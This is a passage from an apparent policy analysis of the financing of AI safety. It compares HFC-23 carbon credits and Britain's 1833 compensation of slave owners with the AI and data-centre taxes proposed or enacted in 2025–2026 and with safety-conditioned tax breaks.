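By mid-2010, about twenty HFC-23 projects had received 52 per cent of all the credits issued under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, according to *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*, by a UNFCCC panel of technical advisers. The panel noted that credits could be worth more to a factory than the HCFC-22 itself. One Indian company reported that credits made up 88 per cent of its revenue in 2007, according to *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. China taxed revenue from the credits at 65 per cent, which gave its government a reason to defend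 the mechanism too.

### Making more in order to destroy more

The UN designed its rules to prevent abuse. Factories built after the scheme became known could not join, which excluded the new entrants that a payment for reductions can attract. An existing factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The rules also capped the ratio of waste to product used to calculate credits at the factory's lowest in those years, or at 3 per cent if that was lower.

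Both limits depended on the factory's own past behaviour. The UN announced the programme in 2003 but used data up to 2004, so managers had time to increase their waste before the baseline was fixed. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Wara that managers did increase it.

The limits also left factories with an incentive to produce waste once the scheme was running. If the factory in the example had cut its ratio from 3 to 1.5 per cent, it would have lost half its credits, worth about €21 million.

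Monitoring reports suggest that many managers understood this. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) found that eleven factories ran at or just above the ratio that earned the most credits. Two others made much less waste during periods when they had already reached their annual limit and could earn no more credits. One of them, in China, averaged a ratio of 1.1 per cent over five months, although its lowest reported annual figure before the scheme was 1.64 per cent. The UN panel noted that the factory's output of HCFC-22 was normal at the time, so a slowdown can't explain the difference.

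HCFC-22 production also tracked the scheme's rules. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The UN panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the limit. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concluded that the rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the factories made.

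The UN panel was more cautious about the waste ratio, noting that it varies with the age of the catalyst and how hard the factory is run. The panel also noted that waste uses up fluorine, so managers have some reason to reduce waste anyway. But similar behaviour appeared in Russia under a related scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas at two chemical plants there rose dramatically after crediting began in 2008.

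When a factory made a tonne of HFC-23 only to destroy it, the gas did no direct damage. But whoever bought the 11,700 credits for it could emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, with no real cut elsewhere to offset them.

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics overlooked factories that earned too few credits. Suppose a factory would have released 80 tonnes of HFC-23 without the scheme, but produces 100 to match its baseline and earns credits for destroying all 100. A growing factory with the same baseline would have released 120 tonnes. It destroys all 120 but earns credits for only 100. The first factory's 20 tonnes of undeserved credits offset the second's 20 tonnes of uncredited cuts.

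They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found it likely that these errors nearly balanced. This finding depends on how much the factories would have polluted without the scheme, which nobody can observe. In their three scenarios, emissions across developing countries between 2002 and 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes. The scheme may therefore have done little harm to the climate overall, even though it rewarded some factories for making unnecessary waste.

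### Europe bans the credits

From 2008 to 2010, Europe spent €1.8 billion on credits for destroying HFC-23, while the destruction itself cost €25.6 million, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013). The European Commission proposed a ban on the credits in November 2010. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) prohibited their use from 1 January 2013, but let companies use older credits for their 2012 emissions until 30 April. Europe's market for the credits had lasted about seven years.

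Some of the case for the ban was economic, because recipients could inflate the baseline. Critics proposed limiting credits to HFC-23 waste of no more than 1 per cent of HCFC-22 output, or an even lower share, and the UN scheme later adopted the 1 per cent limit. A factory then gained nothing by raising its waste above that limit, but it could still gain by making more HCFC-22.

The moral objection would apply even with a perfect baseline. It holds that someone who can stop harming others at very little cost should do so without being paid. In answers to questions about the ban, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Emissions Trading* (2010), the Commission argued that such cheap cuts should be the developing countries' own responsibility. Asked about the UN's separate review of the credits, it said that doubts about the baseline were not its only reason for acting. The climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard,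 condemned the credits' "total lack of environmental integrity", according to Eco-Business' *EU plans to clamp down on carbon trading scam*.

But few of these critics opposed all payment to the factories; they were angry mainly about the profit. The Commission would consider payments that covered only the actual cost. The Environmental Investigation Agency accused China of demanding a "climate ransom", but also criticised China and India for blocking talks on using an international fund to pay for destruction at factories outside the scheme. There is little sign that Europeans thought making refrigerant was shameful before the credits made it so lucrative, so in this case the subsidy itself seems to have attracted moral condemnation.

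Other factors help explain the ban. The recipients were foreign companies with no votes in Europe. The same regulation banned credits for destroying nitrous oxide at factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, partly because European producers were losing business to foreign rivals that earned the credits. The Commission also expected other projects to supply enough credits, so the ban would cost European companies little. Carbon traders and industry groups campaigned unsuccessfully against it.

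Ending the payments created a risk that factories would keep making HFC-23 and release it. An official at the Chinese fund that collected the tax on credits warned that this might happen. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the projects would emit the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme. In 2016, governments replaced the payments with a requirement by amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so that countries must destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

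### Twenty million pounds for slave owners

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 applied to most of the British Empire, where more than 800,000 people were enslaved. Parliament gave their owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. Fowler (2020), in *Britain’s Slave Owner Compensation Loan, reparations and tax havenry*, puts the sum at 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual income.

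The government borrowed the money. The historian Kris Manjapra describes a £15 million loan that the bankers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore agreed to provide in August 1835, to which the government later added £5 million. Britain had no income tax at the time, so the interest came mainly from duties on goods such as tea, sugar and spirits. General taxpayers therefore paid for the slave owners' compensation.

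Slave owners had less room to inflate their claims than the HFC-23 factories did. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, officials kept registers of enslaved people, and the Slavery Abolition Act 1833 based valuations on sale prices from 1823 to 1830. Parliament had also fixed the total, so an owner who claimed too much took money from other owners rather than the Treasury.

Owners received unpaid labour as well as cash. From 1 August 1834, the Act freed children under six but forced most other people to become "apprentices" to their former owners. Apprentices had to work up to 45 hours a week without wages. Field workers were due to be freed in 1840 and the rest in 1838. Antigua and Bermuda skipped this stage. Elsewhere, apprentices protested and campaigners in Britain publicised floggings and other abuses. Under this pressure, the colonial legislatures freed all remaining apprentices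 on 1 August 1838, two years early for the field workers.

### Why Parliament paid

*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, a Bank of England working paper by Anson and Bennett, describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Slave owners and their allies sat in both houses of Parliament. Ministers first offered the owners a £15 million loan and planned a twelve-year apprenticeship. The loan became a £20 million gift after the owners protested, and Parliament shortened the apprenticeship in response to protests from abolitionists.

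This bargaining is evidence that the owners would consent if paid enough, but not that abolition would have failed without the payment. Electoral reform in 1832 had weakened the owners in Parliament, and a huge revolt in Jamaica over the winter of 1831–32 had shown how dangerous it was to continue slavery. Parliament might have abolished slavery a few years later for less money, but hundreds of thousands of people would have remained enslaved in the meantime.

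Hundreds of thousands of Britons had signed petitions against slavery, which was strong public condemnation compared with any case considered so far, but the government still paid the owners. Waldman's emphasis on influence helps explain this, because most petitioners couldn't vote, while many owners were MPs or knew MPs. Opinion about the owners was also more divided than opinion about slavery. Many who condemned slavery accepted that Parliament had allowed the owners to buy people as property, and that the country should share the cost of ending it. Other abolitionists replied that nobody could rightfully own a person, and that any compensation belonged to the enslaved.

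Like the reduction payment, compensating slave owners implied that the people being paid held the rights. The recipients were not necessarily grateful. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* includes a letter in which the head of St Vincent's governing council complained about the compensation before the Act had passed.

### How later generations judged it

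In February 2018, the British Treasury posted on Twitter that "millions of you helped end the slave trade through your taxes". The post explained that the government had only finished repaying the money it borrowed for abolition in 2015. Olusoga's *British Treasury’s tweet shows slavery still misunderstood* criticised the message, and the Treasury deleted it. AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans* reports that Caribbean leaders seeking reparations called the message duplicitous, dishonest and immoral. The taxpayers it congratulated included descendants of the enslaved people, who had received no compensation.

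According to the Treasury's reply to a freedom-of-information request, *FOI2018 00186 Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2018), the government rolled the debt over into later bonds, and finally into one with no fixed repayment date, which it redeemed on 1 February 2015. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* points out that this doesn't mean the whole original loan was still outstanding until then.

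By 2018 few people in Britain would have defended giving money to slave owners, but public disapproval could not undo the payment, because the recipients had been dead for more than a century. People who object to it now can campaign for reparations to the descendants of the enslaved, but that would be a new payment and would need its own political support.

### Paying once and paying every year

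Borrowing helped protect the compensation. Taxpayers still paid interest every year (£700,000 on £20 million, at an illustrative rate of 3.5 per cent), but it went to bondholders who had lent money to the state. If a later Parliament had refused to pay, it would have defaulted on its debt and made future borrowing more expensive, while the slave owners kept their money. If Parliament had instead promised each owner an annual pension for as long as they enslaved nobody, abolitionists could have attacked the payments in every budget.

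The apprenticeship was closer to such a continuing payment, although the owners received it as forced labour from the people who had been enslaved. It ended early, and the owners received no extra compensation for the labour they lost. The comparison is imperfect, since forced labour was a continuing cruelty as well as an economic cost, but when opinion changed, the owners lost the labour and kept the cash they had been granted under the same law.

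HFC-23 credits were also a continuing payment, although a one-time grant could have paid for each factory's equipment. Munnings and colleagues cite a cost of about $13.6 million to install the equipment at a factory and $35,000 a year to run it. At that price, equipping 19 factories would have cost about $260 million, a small fraction of what Europe spent on credits in three years. A law could then have required the owners to keep the equipment running at their own expense. Without such a law, a factory could have switched the equipment off after receiving its grant, and nobody would have had a further payment to withhold.

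A one-off payment of this kind buys acceptance of a law, and the law changes what people do. In the compute example, a legal requirement to adopt the safety practices costs the developer 304 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a single payment of 6,080 would cover that cost permanently. But a later majority could repeal the requirement, and the developer would then keep the money and drop the practices. Abolition was harder to reverse, because repeal would have meant enslaving some 800,000 free people again, whereas a developer can quickly cancel an outside evaluation.

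An annual grant of 304 gives the developer a reason to continue the practices, because the money stops if it abandons them, but legislators have to approve the money every year. A single payment would also raise a problem with companies founded later, which would have to obey the same law and might demand the same compensation. One-off grants are therefore better suited to safety work that lasts, such as building a secure data centre, than to evaluation and monitoring, which a developer has to repeat for each new model.

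## AI taxes proposed and passed in 2025 and 2026

American politicians proposed many taxes on AI in 2025 and 2026, but none of the main ones would charge developers for frontier training compute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a survey from Vanderbilt University, lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water to a tax on layoffs, but none of its 34 headings is a tax on training compute. The closest are taxes on AI chips, on data centres' electricity and on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Proposals to price frontier development come from essays and articles, and no legislature has voted on one.

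### Virginia's tax on electricity

In June 2026 Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, adopted what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. Whoever pays a data centre's electricity bill owes the tax, as do sites that generate their own power. The rate is the same for training frontier models as for any other computing.

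The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax raises $600 million when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 60 billion, they would pay $660 million and get back about $60 million, so their average rate would fall to about 1 cent. Above the limit, the average rate keeps falling as the industry uses more electricity, whereas a Pigouvian tax rate would fall only if each extra unit did less harm.

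Virginia's electricity tax was a compromise. The state exempts data centres from its 5.3 per cent sales tax on servers and software, and the Senate had proposed ending this exemption in 2027. The final budget kept the exemption and added the electricity tax. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) puts the exemption's cost at about $1.9 billion a year. Data-centre operators see a new tax on their bills, but the two measures together still give them a net subsidy of about $1.3 billion a year, about a third less than before.

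Virginia had collected $91.4 million by the end of October, of the $600 million it expects by June, according to *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026). The money goes to education and health care, not to the electricity grid. In *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) notes that the money helps reduce premiums for 200,000 Virginians and warns that the state could gain a stake in having more data centres built. Those Virginians might defend the tax, as families with children in free pre-kindergarten classes might defend Philadelphia's drinks tax. But a government that relies on the revenue has less reason to want the taxed activity to shrink.

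A bill in Congress would address grid costs more directly. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 62–33 to make large data centres pay more of the cost of the infrastructure that supplies them, but the House still had to consider the bill. The bill would recover this cost from the companies that cause it without creating a tax.

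### Proposals in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027, proposed an excise tax on data-centre operators in August 2026 and published draft legislation in October. The tax would take a percentage of gross receipts (revenue before costs). The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a low single-digit rate, but the draft legislation leaves the rate blank. Wyden wants to use the money mainly to help people who lose their jobs to AI. His staff also write that the tax will not end data-centre development, so it is not meant to reduce that development.

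Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent of taxing the AI industry and says she has called for a tax focused on data centres' energy use. Such a tax could correct for pollution if its rate matched the damage from each kilowatt-hour. It would be poorly suited to reducing the risk from dangerous models, because electricity use predicts that risk even less reliably than compute does.

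Other senators would go further. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists Democrat Ruben Gallego's proposal for a 10 per cent tax on data-centre revenue and Republican Bernie Moreno's bill for a 100 per cent tax on state and local aid to large AI data centres. Moreno's bill would make Virginia's exemption worthless to those centres.

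Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a different kind of tax on 18 June 2026. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require leading AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. The tax would not change the price of compute. In the running example, the public would own half of the developer's surplus of 1,600, but the developer would still use 40 units because that amount would still maximise the surplus. The two law professors who proposed the idea argue in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that public ownership would also give people a voice inside the companies. Any effect on safety would have to come from how the fund used that voice, and a fund that depended on AI profits might not vote for caution.

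Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies and spend them on workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. The fund is part of a policy plan, and nothing published ties a company's contribution to the harm it does. OpenAI has revived a related idea from its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a fund that would share the gains from owning AI companies.

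### Replacing taxes on work

About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, so a country in which AI did much of the work could grow richer while its tax revenue shrank. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, added at the point of sale. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would not owe the surcharge, because it would sell no tokens.

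*Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, considers how AI might erode taxes on wages and later taxes on consumption. In a shorter article for Brookings, *Future tax policy*, they advise governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. A chatbot that plans someone's holiday is a final service, while a model that helps a company develop a drug is part of the cost of making the drug. Taxing the drug company's compute would discourage it from using the cheapest method of production. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxing the resources that highly autonomous AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term. Their advice is about raising money efficiently, so it does not rule out a tax on compute meant to correct harm, just as a tax on coal can be sensible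 although coal is an input.

A paper excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026) recommends a national sales tax on AI use, whose rate an independent body would adjust as AI causes more or less unemployment. The rate could fall below zero, making the tax a subsidy. This might work for unemployment, which grows over months and which governments already measure, although deciding how much of it AI caused would be difficult. A government could not wait to measure the harm from a catastrophe before setting the rate.

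The table gives the position in December 2026, including the risk-weighted compute permits that Christoph proposed in the World Economic Forum article.

| Proposal | What it charges for | Who pays | Main purpose | Does the charge follow harm? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Electricity | Data-centre operators | State revenue | No | In force until June 2028 |
| Wyden | Data-centre receipts | Data-centre operators | Help for workers and communities | No | Draft bill |
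| Warren | Data-centre energy | Data-centre operators | Sharing gains | Possibly, for pollution | Proposal |
| Sanders | Company shares, once | Leading AI companies | Public ownership | No | Bill introduced |
| Kelly | Contributions to a fund | Technology companies | Workers, infrastructure, environment | No | Policy plan |
| Token tax | Use of AI models | Sellers and customers | Economic risks from automation | No | Research proposal |
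| Korinek and Lockwood | Final AI services, later AI systems' resources | Consumers, later AI systems | Replacing lost revenue | No | Research |
| Indexed sales tax | Use of AI | Sellers and customers | Adjusting to job losses | Yes, through unemployment | Research proposal |
| Calero | Research compute | Largest developers | Slowing dangerous progress | In principle | Essay |
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training | Developers | Limiting risk | Yes, through a safety multiplier | Article |

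Only the last two aim at harm from frontier training. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticise lawmakers for debating which tax they want before deciding what it should achieve. The bills in Congress will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, but Mayer Brown expects their sponsors to reintroduce them.

### Calero's cap and progressive tax

Felipe Calero's essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* sets out a way to charge for frontier development itself. He is not sure that slowing down will ever be desirable, but he wants governments to have the means ready in case they find strong evidence of catastrophic risk, or in case AI systems start to speed up AI research faster than society can adapt.

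Calero's plan would limit the compute that each company uses for research and development in a year. Above a threshold high enough to spare small companies, each further unit would carry a higher tax than the one before, up to a hard cap. A separate cap on any single training run would prevent a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one huge model. Calero targets all research compute, not just final training runs, because companies use research compute to find the more efficient methods that drive progress.

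His reasoning is close to Weitzman's. He intends the cap for catastrophic risks, where harm may jump at some level, and the tax for broader social harms that rise more smoothly.

Calero gives no figure for the threshold, the tax rates or the yearly cap. The only compute limit he gives, 10^27 FLOP for a training run, is an illustration. To see how the parts would fit together in the running example, suppose the first 15 units are untaxed, the rate then rises by 3 with each unit, and the cap is 30 units. The developer's demand for compute may grow as its methods improve.

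| Value of one more unit | Compute used | Tax rate on the last unit | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 2C | 25 | 30 | 150 |
| 120 − 2C | 29 | 42 | 294 |
| 130 − 2C | 30 (the cap) | 45 | 337.5 |

In the first row the developer stops at 25 units, as it did under the flat tax of 30, but it pays only 150 instead of 750 because most of its compute is taxed lightly or not at all. Developers would accept this tax more easily, but the remaining harm is still 750. Firms with fixed costs of up to 1,225 would enter, when only those with fixed costs of up to 625 should.

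Calero would raise a company's cap if it produced an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress safely. This would reward only developers held back by their cap. In the last row, without the tax, raising the cap from 30 to 40 would be worth 400 to the developer, more than the 320 it would cost to adopt the safety practices on 40 units. With the tax, the developer would use only one more unit and gain 2.5. The tax therefore removes most of the reason to earn a higher cap, and a government that wanted both the tax and this incentive would also have to lower the tax for safe developers.

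Calero rejects a flat token tax because it falls on how widely people use AI, whereas the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control comes mainly from how capable the models are. A flat tax would also hit a tool that helps someone do their job as heavily as one that replaces them. To deal with unemployment, he suggests taxing AI use at a rate that rises with the model's capability, though he accepts that capability is hard to measure. Companies could also escape a high rate by running open-weight models themselves.

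He thinks bans on new data centres are too broad. They would hold back frontier research, but also the use of existing models and of scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They would also slow the spread of weaker AI, which gives institutions a chance to practise.

He also argues against a six-month pause in large training runs because chips and methods would keep improving during it, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards. The pause would also come too early if dangerous capabilities were still some way off. He would rather slow progress for longer as those capabilities approach, when researchers can study them and safety work achieves most.

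He finds tradable permits less appealing for AI than for carbon, because a FLOP used in frontier research does not do the same harm as one used at a small start-up. Christoph's scheme partly addresses this by requiring fewer permits from developers with better safeguards. But that adjustment depends on how careful a developer is, not on how far its research advances the frontier.

Calero acknowledges that companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold or describe research as ordinary use of their models. Limits on each company would also restrict the leading companies first and let others catch up. His definition covers almost any compute whose results benefit research, so it would probably include safety research. In the race that Jensen and colleagues modelled, making that compute more expensive sometimes increased the risk of disaster.

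### Relocation and measurement

Virginia offers some evidence on whether taxes drive data centres away. The state's legislative auditors used to assume that 90 to 100 per cent of data-centre activity was there because of the sales-tax exemption. They have cut that to about half, Heckt reports in *JLARC: Data center tax break accounts for 60% of Virginia’s incentive spending*, and they think access to power and local acceptance increasingly matter more. Half is still a lot for a state where, according to one senator, data centres account for more than 90 per cent of economic investment. But other states are restricting data centres too, which Vivian Watts, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, said gives the state "leverage we never had before" (WVTF, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*, 2026).

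This evidence concerns moves between American states, while opponents of a national tax worry about moves abroad. A token tax avoids part of the problem because a customer's country can charge it wherever the servers are. Wyden's staff would tax services that data centres in space sell to American customers, but have not decided how to treat data centres in other countries. A government could tax frontier training by charging for the compute used to train every model sold in its territory, as the European Union charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports. The government would need reliable records of training done abroad, and the charge would miss models that a company used only internally.

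The unit of taxation is also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify one token. Electricity is easier to measure because meters already record it, but they can't show what the servers were doing.

Receipts are hard to count when a company runs a data centre for its own AI products, because it doesn't sell the service to anyone. Wyden's staff would calculate minimum receipts for the largest companies from their costs plus a normal profit. If a centre cost $100 million a year to run and the rules added 10 per cent for profit, a 3 per cent tax would apply to $110 million and raise $3.3 million, even if the company reported no sales. For research compute, Calero would rely on companies' internal records and check them by subtracting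 the compute that serves customers from the total a company owns. A company could exaggerate the compute that serves customers, so he keeps the cap on single training runs, which are harder to disguise.

### China and useful applications

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that a compute tax would push investment abroad and weaken American leadership in AI. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies could overtake them and build the dangerous systems instead. Calero replies that the United States and China might reach an agreement, or that America's lead might grow large enough for it to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower progress in America would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less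 capable. This argument is plausible while Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, but it weakens as they discover more for themselves, so it supports a temporary slowdown better than a permanent tax.

ITIF also warns that a tax on compute would make useful AI more expensive for small firms, drug developers, weather forecasters and banks that detect fraud. This is a strong objection to taxing all compute, but Calero's threshold addresses it. A charge that begins only at the scale of the largest developers' research would not apply to a hospital's own computing, though the hospital might still pay some of the cost through higher prices for frontier models.

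Taxes on receipts can be severe even at low rates, because they ignore costs. Suppose a data centre takes in $100 million and makes $5 million in profit. A 3 per cent tax on receipts would take $3 million, or 60 per cent of the profit, unless the centre raised its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that Wyden's tax could push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the country. Unlike a Pigouvian tax, which would close a data centre only if its benefits were smaller than its full cost to society, a tax on receipts could close one that benefits society overall.

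### Passing a tax by simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them by refusing to end debate. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts this as an advantage of taxes over most other kinds of AI regulation.

Not every design has this advantage, because Senate rules let any senator challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. A tax on research compute would probably survive such a challenge, but a cap on compute or a duty to accept outside evaluation probably would not. Congress could therefore use this route for only part of Calero's plan. A levy with a safety rebate fits better, since both the charge and the rebate change how much the treasury collects.

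A simple majority is also not enough while the president is opposed. Democrats will control both houses in 2027, with 55 or 56 Senate seats according to *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) by the law firm Akin, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto by Donald Trump. Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* reports that Republicans in Congress have been largely quiet about a new AI tax. Akin thinks the two parties are more likely to agree on removing existing tax breaks. For example, stopping AI data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Mayer Brown suggests that Congress could attach these measures to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the renewal of highway funding.

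The simple-majority route also makes repeal easier. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation in 2022 and cut its credits the same way in 2025, both times without any votes from the other party. If an AI tax passed the Senate with 51 votes in 2029, a new majority could repeal it with 51 votes in 2033. The tax would be slightly better protected than those credits were, because repealing it would reduce revenue. Under Senate rules, a reconciliation bill usually can't add to the deficit beyond the period it covers, typically ten years, so a permanent repeal would need savings or revenue from elsewhere. This could prevent the repeal of a large tax, but would be only a minor obstacle to repealing a small one.

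Virginia's tax is part of a two-year budget, so it ends in June 2028 unless the legislature votes to keep it. To end it, opponents only have to block an agreement to renew it, while opponents of a permanent federal tax would need both houses of Congress and the president to repeal it. The budget passed the Senate by 23 votes to 16 and the House of Delegates by 71 to 22. But those votes were for a $75 billion spending plan, so they are little evidence of how many legislators would support the tax alone.

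### Fair shares and public costs

Supporters of these taxes mostly appeal to fairness and the public interest, and rarely argue that training a powerful model is wrong. Ramzanali writes that taxes can make companies "pay their fair share", discourage layoffs and limit concentrations of power. Wyden's staff want the burden to fall on the companies "causing the data center boom and most able to pay". Republican critics of the industry use similar terms. Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" and wants them to work "for the public good", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

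Most of this language describes the tax as a contribution or as payment for a cost, which on Waldman's account should provoke less resentment than an accusation of wrongdoing. But a company's fair share depends on its wealth, and a payment for grid costs depends on its electricity use, so neither gives a reason to charge more for a more dangerous model.

Some of the anger is harsher, but it is usually directed at data centres. Akin reports that voters backed limits on them in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-November 2026. A developer could satisfy many of those voters by training the same model somewhere else.

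## Benefits offered to AI developers on condition of safety

Most American states already subsidise AI by giving up tax revenue. CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure* reports that 38 states have some form of sales-tax break for data centres. A government that wanted safer AI could make these breaks conditional on safety practices, or offer developers a new benefit for adopting such practices.

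### The tax breaks data centres receive

States set the terms of these breaks but often don't cap the total, and the cost has grown far beyond what they expected. When Virginia approved its exemption in 2008, officials thought it would cost about $1.5 million a year. Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets* puts the cost at $65 million in the 2017 fiscal year and $1.6 billion in 2025. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found that Georgia had raised its cost estimate for 2026 by 664 per cent, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. Fortune (2026) cites the group's finding that at least 14 states don't disclose how much revenue they lose.

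The federal government lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips and pays tax at 21 per cent. An immediate deduction saves it $21 million in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, but at 5 per cent interest those savings would be worth only about $19.1 million today. Deducting the cost immediately is worth about $1.9 million more, just under 2 per cent of the price. Virginia's exemption from its 5.3 per cent sales tax would save the company $5.3 million on the same purchase.

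Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, although that figure covers all of their business and all kinds of tax break. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so a deduction is worth little to them for now. They benefit indirectly if the owners of the chips they rent pass on some of the saving.

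The conditions on state tax breaks for data centres mostly concern investment and local costs. Kentucky requires an investment of $25 million in its smaller counties and $450 million in its largest (Leddy, *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, 2026). Other states have sought to make data centres pay for new power lines or report their water use (Bloomberg Tax, *Data Center Tax Breaks at Risk as States Rethink Cost and Impact*, 2026). None of these conditions concerns the models that companies train there.

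### Ohio and the states that pulled back

Ohio's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost the state almost $1.57 billion in 2025, nearly 12 times the official forecast. Local exemptions cost another $446.3 million, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. The legislature tried to abolish the state exemption that year, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. In May 2026 he told officials to stop considering new applications while legislators studied the industry, but companies that already had the exemption kept it.

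The pause did not settle the dispute over the tax break. A last-minute attempt to pass data-centre regulations failed in June because of that dispute, according to Donaldson's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Donaldson's *DeWine* (2026) reports that DeWine left the decision to his successor in August.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists Utah and Ohio as states that have moved to limit or condition data-centre incentives because of their social impact. Leddy reports that the governors of Illinois and Massachusetts also paused new applications, and that Maine made data centres opening from August 2026 ineligible for certain incentives. But Bloomberg Tax found in June that state legislatures had mostly rejected outright repeal. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) says lawmakers were weighing lost revenue,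 demand on the electricity grid and water use, so the pressure on these tax breaks has come from concerns that have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### Taking a break away from unsafe developers

Suppose a sales-tax exemption lowers the price of a unit of compute from 21.2 to 20 for the developer in the running example. The government now limits the exemption to developers with safety practices. An unsafe unit then costs 21.2, as it would if the government had kept the exemption for everyone and taxed unsafe compute at 1.2 per unit. The treasury collects the same revenue under both policies.

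A tax this small would not persuade the developer to adopt practices that cost 8 per unit of compute. The developer would instead use 39.4 units rather than 40 and pay about 47 in tax. But if the practices had a fixed yearly cost, the developer would adopt them as long as they cost less than about 48, the amount its surplus would fall if it lost the exemption. A company buying $1 billion of servers in Virginia saves $53 million through the exemption, which could pay for a lot of outside evaluation. The threat of losing a tax break is therefore better suited to evaluation and security than to precautions whose cost rises with every unit of compute.

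Ending a tax break may sound different to the public from introducing a tax, even when the money is the same. DeWine's spokesman said Ohio would pause "new offers of this tax incentive". Kent Smith, a Democratic state senator, complained that a "tax cut for billion dollar companies got out of control". Both could argue that the state should stop being so generous without having to argue that running a data centre is wrong. On Waldman's account, ending a benefit should therefore require less moral consensus than introducing a selective tax.

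But Ohio paused the exemption for every new applicant. If a state withdrew it only from developers without safety practices, they could reasonably take that as an accusation. Recipients also come to regard an established tax break as theirs. Ohio's business groups and trade unions warned that even a pause on new exemptions could drive investment to other states. Popular Information describes a 2014 agreement with an Amazon affiliate that could last until 2055, and a state would find it hard to add a safety condition to such an agreement.

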